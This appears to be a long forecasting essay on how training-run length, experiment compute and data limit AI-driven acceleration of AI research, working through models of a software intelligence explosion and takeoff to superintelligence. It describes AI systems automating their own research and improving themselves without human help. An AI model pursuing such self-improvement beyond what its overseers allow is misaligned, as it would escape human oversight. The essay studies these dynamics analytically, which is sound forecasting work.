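Using less data also lowers the useful batch size, so a tenth of the tokens still takes about 30% of the steps. The smaller model needs as many steps as before, so its floor falls only if the new design also has fewer layers in sequence. A second tenfold gain of that kind would bring the run down to 21 hours rather than the 5 hours the identity gives. Because the 0.12-second figure is so uncertain, this floor might be anywhere from a few hours to about nine days.

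Most of today's runs are far above this floor, and their length depends on how many chips the developer has. The floor would start to matter if AI systems directing the research made training so efficient that a developer had more chips than a run could use.

Post-training may get longer, because a developer that wants a model to do research will probably train it on research tasks, which can take a long time. With day-long attempts, 1,000 updates take about two to four months at a staleness of 8 to 16. Finding better methods faster doesn't help much if each attempt has to wait for an experiment to finish.

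### The ceiling at faster rates of progress

Epoch AI's formula for the longest run worth doing adds the growth rates of methods and price-performance, and divides 12 months by the sum. With price-performance improving 1.35x a year, different rates of algorithmic progress give:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest run worth doing | Value of a 1-month run | Value of a 3-month run | Value of a 6-month run |
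|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.6 months | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| 10x | 4.6 months | 47% | 92% | 96% |
| 100x | 2.4 months | 74% | 98% | 57% |
| 1,000x | 1.7 months | 90% | 81% | 27% |

*The last three columns give the effective compute as a share of the largest possible for the same budget and deadline.*

The limit is the time it takes for methods and chips together to become e (about 2.72) times better. It falls slowly because progress compounds. A yearly factor of 100x is two tenfold gains in a row, and 1,000x is three, so going from 10x to 1,000x multiplies the yearly factor by 100 but only triples the pace. Methods would have to improve about 120,000x a year to bring the limit down to one month, and by more than 10^22 times a year to bring it down to a week.

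A developer that ignored the ceiling would also lose only a modest amount. At 1,000x a year, one that kept doing three-month runs would lose about a fifth of the effective compute it could have had, but six-month runs would be a serious mistake.

These limits are too low if part of the progress doesn't require a new run. Suppose methods improve 100x a year and half of that progress (in logarithmic terms) comes from post-training, which a developer can apply to a finished base model. Only the other half, 10x a year, is a reason to delay the run, so the limit is 4.6 months instead of 2.4. If the post-training half came instead from upgrades to a run already under way, the limit would be 3.3 months, because upgrades don't improve the part of the run already finished.

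If methods improve 1,000x a year, runs longer than two months become a poor use of chips, but a run still needs the same number of steps, and each step still takes as long, unless the new methods happen to change them. The longest worthwhile run could then be too short to train the largest models efficiently. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline assumptions, an H100 cluster can efficiently train with up to 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, but with only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 1.7 months. A developer limited to 1.7 months would have a reason to train a smaller model.

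### How fast pretraining is improving

OpenAI's loss figures from November 2026 are the most striking evidence that progress has sped up. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, which measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, a drop that would take about 15 months at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

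Putting this sevenfold change into the ceiling formula would be wrong, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each model. The second line also covers less than a year. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

The fast fall could also have happened without faster research. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had more chips by then than it had used for earlier runs. At a steady 3x a year, two years of better methods would give a ninefold gain in a single model, which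 could appear in the data as a sudden jump. This seems at least as likely to me as a sevenfold acceleration. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

In the same thread, gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates are that the largest runs take three to four months, so even in a period of rapid progress, the gap between new base models may have been longer than a training run.

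Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note from 5 December on why progress in capability scores didn't speed up as much as progress in loss. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a better base could score lower than expected if it gained less from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

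Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家, his colleague McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI systems take over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. If compute per run stayed the same while a developer's fleet tripled, a run using the same share of the fleet would take a third as long.

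Smaller experiments give a lower estimate of the rate of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes with public data, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, far less than a frontier run uses, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they make about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. At that rate, the longest run worth doing would be about 13 months.

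This estimate is probably too low for frontier developers, which have private methods and much larger runs. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory, and their experiment couldn't measure that.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how AI changes research work. It reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

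Even a true fourfold gain in output wouldn't make research four times as fast. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, which weights labour only slightly more than R&D compute, quadrupling labour with the same compute makes progress 2.1 times as fast.

The pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the added pace, Anthropic would be moving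 at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Estimates of the doubling range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

Cotra (2026), who didn't take part in the assessment, works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what doubling the pace of capabilities progress would require. Capabilities depend on both methods and training compute, so if compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. If methods used to provide half of the growth in effective compute, they now have to improve three times as fast, and if they provided two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part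 in it. Experiments also need compute, and if compute and labour matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to perhaps 10 times because ideas get harder to find as the easiest ones are used up.

Before that last adjustment, Greenblatt's weights give a lower estimate of about 3.5x to 7.4x. The difference comes entirely from giving labour a slightly larger role. Cotra takes informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic staff as support for her figure, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence, as Anthropic's own caution about the 4x suggests.

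If methods used to improve 3x a year and now compound 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra estimates, they improve about 16x to 27x a year. The longest run worth doing is then 3.3 to 3.9 months, barely longer than the usual run. But part of this progress comes from post-training, which doesn't require a new run. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that open reasoning models with equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If only half of Anthropic's progress requires a new run, the limit is about six to seven months.

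The doubling may have causes other than AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then.

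Tadepalli argues that growth in R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments and the final run use separate chip time. In Greenblatt's model, tripling R&D compute makes progress 1.6 times as fast with no extra labour, though some of the growth in compute only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. When Mythos Preview was new, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

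AI assistance probably speeds up research at Anthropic, but the effect could be anywhere from slight to a doubling. People still chose most of the research goals. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. This shows that models are getting better at the part of research that people still do, but not that Claude has better judgement than people overall, because Anthropic chose cases in which the person had gone wrong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI.

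### Experiments need chips too

A thousand AI researchers can think of experiments much faster than a cluster can run them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits most recent progress to algorithms.

In the example with 500,000 H100s, a 59-day run on 150,000 chips leaves 100,000 for other R&D. Suppose a convincing test of a new method takes 1% of the final run's compute. Each test would occupy all 100,000 chips for 21 hours, so the developer could do about 67 before the run ends. AI systems could choose those tests more carefully, stop bad ones early or learn more from smaller ones, but they couldn't do 670 without more chips or tests that use less compute.

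Some research also needs many chips at the same time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total operations an innovation needs from the hardware it needs. Testing a new way to divide training among chips may take little computation, because nobody has to train a whole model, but it requires a large cluster. Such a test competes with training runs for chips, so the developer has to interrupt a run, wait for it to finish or find another cluster.

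Greenblatt's formula may overstate the gain from extra labour. It lets labour replace compute without limit, so 100 times the labour makes progress 12.6 times as fast even with no new chips. If useful experiments have a minimum size, the true gain would level off sooner. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an immediate shortage of experiment compute, though Anthropic's chip fleet was growing quickly.

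Data research may be easier to automate than other kinds of AI research. Patel and Han recount Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI system could train small models on different mixtures of data and keep the best mixture. This would use many chips but require little judgement about which ideas were promising.

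### Why small trials aren't enough

Results from small trials may not hold for a large model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

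Data filters could fail in a similar way, because a filter that performs best in every small trial might be the wrong one for the final run. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from strict selection. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can use much poorer text, and that strict selection could harm it by leaving so little data that it has to train on the same text dozens of times.

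Small trials can also understate the value of good ideas, because some methods save a larger share of compute in larger runs. In the smallest experiments, the Transformer was only about 6 times as efficient as an older design. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, researchers extrapolated that advantage to about 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. An AI system limited to the smallest experiments would have found a useful improvement but greatly underestimated its benefit at larger scale.

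Some methods became more valuable after their discovery because developers were also training larger models. Past gains may therefore overstate how fast methods would improve if AI research sped up but the number of chips didn't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the correction for this to be small. He supposes that a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the measured gain is about 3x. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might have given 2.5x.

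Davidson made up these numbers, and the argument depends on his guess that companies compare each model with a recent one. With his figures, the longest run worth doing rises only from 8.6 to 9.9 months. The correction would be much larger for estimates that compare methods across many years of growing compute.

Large trial runs will therefore probably remain necessary. On the same 150,000 chips, a trial with a tenth of the final run's compute lasts about six days. If the developer has to see the result before it settles the final design, the trial adds those six days to the final run's 59. A tenfold gain in efficiency would shorten the trial to about 14 hours and the final run to about six days, but the developer would still have to do them one after the other.

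## Estimating how much retraining slows AI-driven progress

If AI systems do the research, a better model finds better methods sooner, and those methods make the next model better still. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if this feedback rapidly accelerates progress without more chips. A long training run delays the feedback, because many new methods can't improve the AI researchers until the developer has used those methods to train a model.

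Most estimates of the feedback use a growth model from economics. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the quality of the software, meaning methods, data and code. E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour raises the pace, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

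Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define this ratio, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that doubling software doubles the amount of AI labour, and that this doubles the speed of research. If r is 1, the next doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last one and takes just as long. If r is 1.5, it needs 1.6 times as much research and takes 21% less time. If r is 0.8, it takes 19% longer, so progress slows.

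Nobody knows r well. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with ranges that together span about 0.4 to 3.2. They measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, and they argue that only experiments can settle the question. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Under either set of estimates, progress might not accelerate at all, with or without retraining.

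Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly software would improve if r stayed near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The first doubling would take four and a half months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. Software would then improve as much during a three-month training run as it now does in two and a half years, but the calculation leaves out training time.

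### Halving the run each time the pace doubles

Tom Davidson tried to account for training time in a March 2025 Forethought note on retraining that he calls rough. In his theoretical version, progress has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it. To double the overall pace, a developer has to double the speed of both.

Davidson estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before AI researchers improve it twice as fast. For the pace of progress to double, the developer also has to halve the training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten the run. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, which takes about 20% longer.

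The delay is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In Davidson's aggressive case, the pace doubles after a single software doubling, and retraining raises that to two. If N is the number of doublings needed, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the last, so the extra time is easy to calculate:

| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Extra time for the pace to double |
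|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 5% |
| 5 | 6 | 19% |
| 2.6 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 2 | 3 | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% |

The 2.6 comes from the values Chan and colleagues use. With Davidson's extra doubling, progress would still accelerate, but their tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

This version overstates the delay by treating research and training as consecutive, when researchers can keep working while a model trains. But Davidson accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if the developer can't divide a run among enough chips.

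### Starting with a 100-day run

Davidson's spreadsheet version gives a much larger delay. It begins just after a developer has used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train the first AI system that can do all AI research. The developer then splits the same chips evenly between research and further training. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote the note.

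The spreadsheet measures how long software takes to become infinitely good. That can't happen in reality, but it gives a common end point for comparing cases:

| N | Months without retraining | Months after a 100-day run | Months after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

*N is the number of software doublings that double the pace before retraining is included. Forethought's note labels N differently for the 30-day runs, but the times only make sense if it means the same thing in both cases.*

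In the main case, where N is 3, progress that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months with it if the first run took 100 days, and 10 months if the first run took 30 days. The delay is so large in the 100-day case because the original model was trained for 100 days on all the chips. With half the chips and the old methods, the developer would need another 200 days to repeat that much training, so early improvements in methods change the model only slowly.

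After 200 days, the model's effective training compute has grown 100-fold according to the note's text but 13-fold according to the table beside it. The note's rules give about 13-fold growth if N is 3 and roughly 100-fold if N is 2, so the text and the table seem to describe different cases. The 13-fold figure goes with the 16-month result.

The spreadsheet also treats the developer as able to keep improving one model indefinitely, adding each day's training to what the model has already had. Ege Erdil, who worked on the limits to splitting a run across chips, made a variant in which each new model has to be trained from scratch. Davidson's note mentions this variant but gives no results from it.

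Suppose the developer trains from scratch, using all its chips for research for 100 days and then for a new 100-day run with the best methods it has found. By Davidson's rules for the main case, the new model has about 9 times the effective compute of the original on day 200, compared with 13 times under continual training. The developer also has no better model until day 200 and does no research during the second 100 days. Training from scratch therefore probably makes the delay longer than the 16-month figure suggests, though a different schedule might reduce the difference.

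### Would the runs still take 100 days?

The theoretical and spreadsheet versions differ mainly in what happens before AI systems take over the research. In the theoretical version, progress speeds up gradually and the developer shortens its runs along the way, so by the time progress is ten times as fast, a 100-day run has become a 10-day run. In the spreadsheet version, progress is already ten times as fast but the latest run still took 100 days. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet version fits a sudden, unexpected automation of research, while the theoretical version fits a gradual one.

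Epoch AI's formula for the longest run worth doing offers a test of the 100-day case. If methods become twice as efficient every month and chips improve at the usual 1.35x a year, the best length is:

**12 / (12 × ln 2 + ln 1.35) = 1.4 months, or about six weeks**

At that pace, a 100-day run would be too long. With the same budget and deadline, it would get only about 60% of the effective compute of a six-week run. A 30-day run would get about 95%, so it would be the more sensible choice of the two.

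The test doesn't rule out a first run of 100 days. The developer would have begun that run before its AI systems could do all the research, when methods were improving more slowly and 100 days was well below the limit. Davidson's spreadsheet also applies each new method immediately, and upgrades during a run raise the limit.

The formula supports the main rule in Davidson's theoretical version. When better methods are the main reason not to train for longer, the best run length is about 1.4 times the time methods take to double in efficiency, so it halves if methods improve twice as fast. A developer that followed the formula would therefore shorten its runs about as fast as the theoretical version requires.

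The largest past runs didn't follow this rule, but they were well below the ceiling, so their developers lost little by keeping the same length. If progress speeds up over a year or more, developers will probably shorten their runs, and a delay of 20% to 35% seems more plausible than a threefold one. If AI systems take over the research within a few months, the first long run could matter much more, and the spreadsheet's twofold to threefold delay is a better estimate.

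### If runs stop getting shorter

The theoretical version can't continue forever, because runs would have to get shorter every time progress sped up. A developer that starts with 90-day runs would need nine-day runs when progress is ten times as fast, and runs of about 21 hours when it is a hundred times as fast. The estimates of the serial floor in the 22-day example covered roughly that range.

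A larger model could reach its floor much sooner. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, H100s start to lose efficiency in a three-month run above a certain amount of compute. Davidson's first run uses five times that amount, so it would already be hard to finish efficiently in 100 days. But the developer could shorten the run if it used batches as large as Zhang and colleagues' results allow.

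Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out what happens if the delay never gets shorter. In their version of the growth model, new research labour depends on the software that existed some fixed time D ago:

**dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ**

Here c and k are constants. If D is three months, the AI systems doing research at any moment reflect software that is at least three months old. Their output over the next three months is therefore finite, and so is their progress. The same is true of every later period, so software never becomes infinitely good, however large r is.

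Progress still accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of software quality doubles every:

**D × ln 2 / ln r**

With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the factor by which software has improved would square about every 6.4 months. For example, software that is a thousand times better than at the start would be about a million times better roughly six months later. With a one-month delay, the same step would take about two months. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, and real software would presumably reach other limits first, but the figures show how strongly the pace can depend on run length when runs can't get shorter.

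Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on this growth model. He calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the generation time. For progress to become infinite within a finite time, the generation time has to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period. This can't happen if the generation time is fixed, however large the gain per round.

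Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose faster computers speed up the AI researchers who design the next ones, so that the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point speed would become infinite. But if no doubling can take less than three months, progress settles at one doubling every three months. Speed then grows 16-fold each year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

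Ord finds a minimum time between AI generations especially plausible. He expects progress to speed up while AI systems shorten that time, then continue at a roughly constant exponential rate until it nears some other limit. But if the factor by which each model improves on the last grew with each generation, progress would keep accelerating even with training runs of fixed length.

Ord gives retraining more weight than Davidson does. He suggests that regulators could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, are less certain. They list long training runs as one of four main obstacles to rapid acceleration but know of no direct evidence of how much the runs would slow it. They also want developers to report how much training runs and experiments delay their research.

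### Models that give retraining less weight

Davidson and Houlden added the extra doubling from the theoretical version to a larger simulation. They assume that AI systems able to do all the research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They hold the number of chips constant and assume that r falls as software approaches its limits.

Retraining hardly changes their results:

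| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 17% | 19% |

*A year of progress means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, from both software and compute.*

It seems odd that retraining would make rapid progress slightly more likely. Part of the difference may be chance, since the main simulation without retraining gives 57% and 18%. The rule also reduces slowdowns as well as speedups, because when progress slows, the developer has time for longer runs and can use the efficiency it had used to shorten them.

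The effect is small partly because of the other assumptions. With the simulation's central values, software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling adds only 5% to the time. Davidson and Houlden still give five as their rough median for the number of doublings, which would make the delay about 19%. Their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for the time it takes to train new models, so the comparison measures only how retraining affects the acceleration after that.

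Their median case also requires shorter runs. They estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so at eight times that pace it would double about every 23 days. The best run length would then be about a month. If the developer couldn't shorten its runs to that length, the simulation would understate the delay.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes three stages. AI systems first automate coding, then match the best human researchers at research taste (choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improve themselves without human help. In the model, progress in the last two stages depends mainly on how quickly research taste improves, how fast good ideas get harder to find, and how much compute the developer has for experiments. The group doesn't list the length of training runs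 among the main drivers of these two stages.

Some simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress fades until the developer gets more chips. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that full automation of coding leads to superintelligence within a year. He raises this to 30% after considering factors outside the model. Adding an explicit training delay would probably matter most in the fastest simulations, since a three-month run takes up a large part of a takeoff that lasts only months.

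In more recent work, Larsen and colleagues expect that if post-training alone produces a superhuman AI researcher, that researcher could most likely build even smarter systems despite a cap on pretraining. For the feedback loop, such a cap is like a pretraining run that never finishes, so the length of post-training would then matter more than the length of pretraining.

Developers can also enlarge the AI workforce without making any model smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns from running AI systems more efficiently from the returns from making them more capable. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model, the developer can often use those copies immediately. Davidson left such improvements out of his retraining estimates and accepts that large ones could allow very fast acceleration.

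Ord doubts that fast improvements of this kind can produce much progress by themselves. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability. If the model itself doesn't change, the gains will probably run out quickly. Cheaper copies might sustain progress for longer, but they also need chips for experiments, and more copies of a mediocre researcher may not replace one excellent researcher.

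### Data as another source of delay

Even a developer with very short training runs needs data for its models to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether a shortage of suitable data would stop the feedback loop. It predicts a delay, but argues that data is unlikely to make the acceleration take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgement rather than a simulation result.

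One cause of delay is that AI systems will invent methods nobody has written about. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and pieces of code. A new method would come with only a few papers, written by the AI systems that discovered it, and current models learn poorly from so few examples. AI systems could therefore become worse at research just after a major discovery, an effect Forethought calls a paradigm tax.

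To teach a model a new method, a developer can have AI systems generate many varied examples of it, or improve training so that models learn from fewer examples. Both take time and chips, and models often learn less from generated examples than from human-written ones.

Another delay comes when AI systems are better than the human experts who supply their data. Developers can now improve a dataset by removing poor text, paying experts for demonstrations, or building training tasks from existing complex software. None of these is enough once the model needs examples better than anything people have produced. AI systems then have to create those examples themselves, for instance by thinking much longer about each problem. Reinforcement learning can already produce results beyond human level in some areas, so Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop at human level.

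Forethought argues that neither problem changes whether progress accelerates. If every round of improvement takes 50% longer, later rounds can still be shorter than earlier ones. The same is true of retraining as long as runs keep getting shorter. A fixed training time is different because it takes up a growing share of each round as research gets faster.

Data problems could make training slower too. If AI systems spend more computation creating training examples, fewer chips are left for experiments and the training run. But the main remedy, a method that learns from less data, could also shorten runs and lower the minimum time set by steps that must happen in sequence.

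Forethought considers a shortage of compute a more serious threat, because past progress may have depended on training runs getting larger. If software would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r would have to be halved. Davidson and Houlden's median would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, although they have already made some allowance for this effect. At 0.6, progress would slow down after the initial boost from AI systems doing the research, even if retraining took no time.
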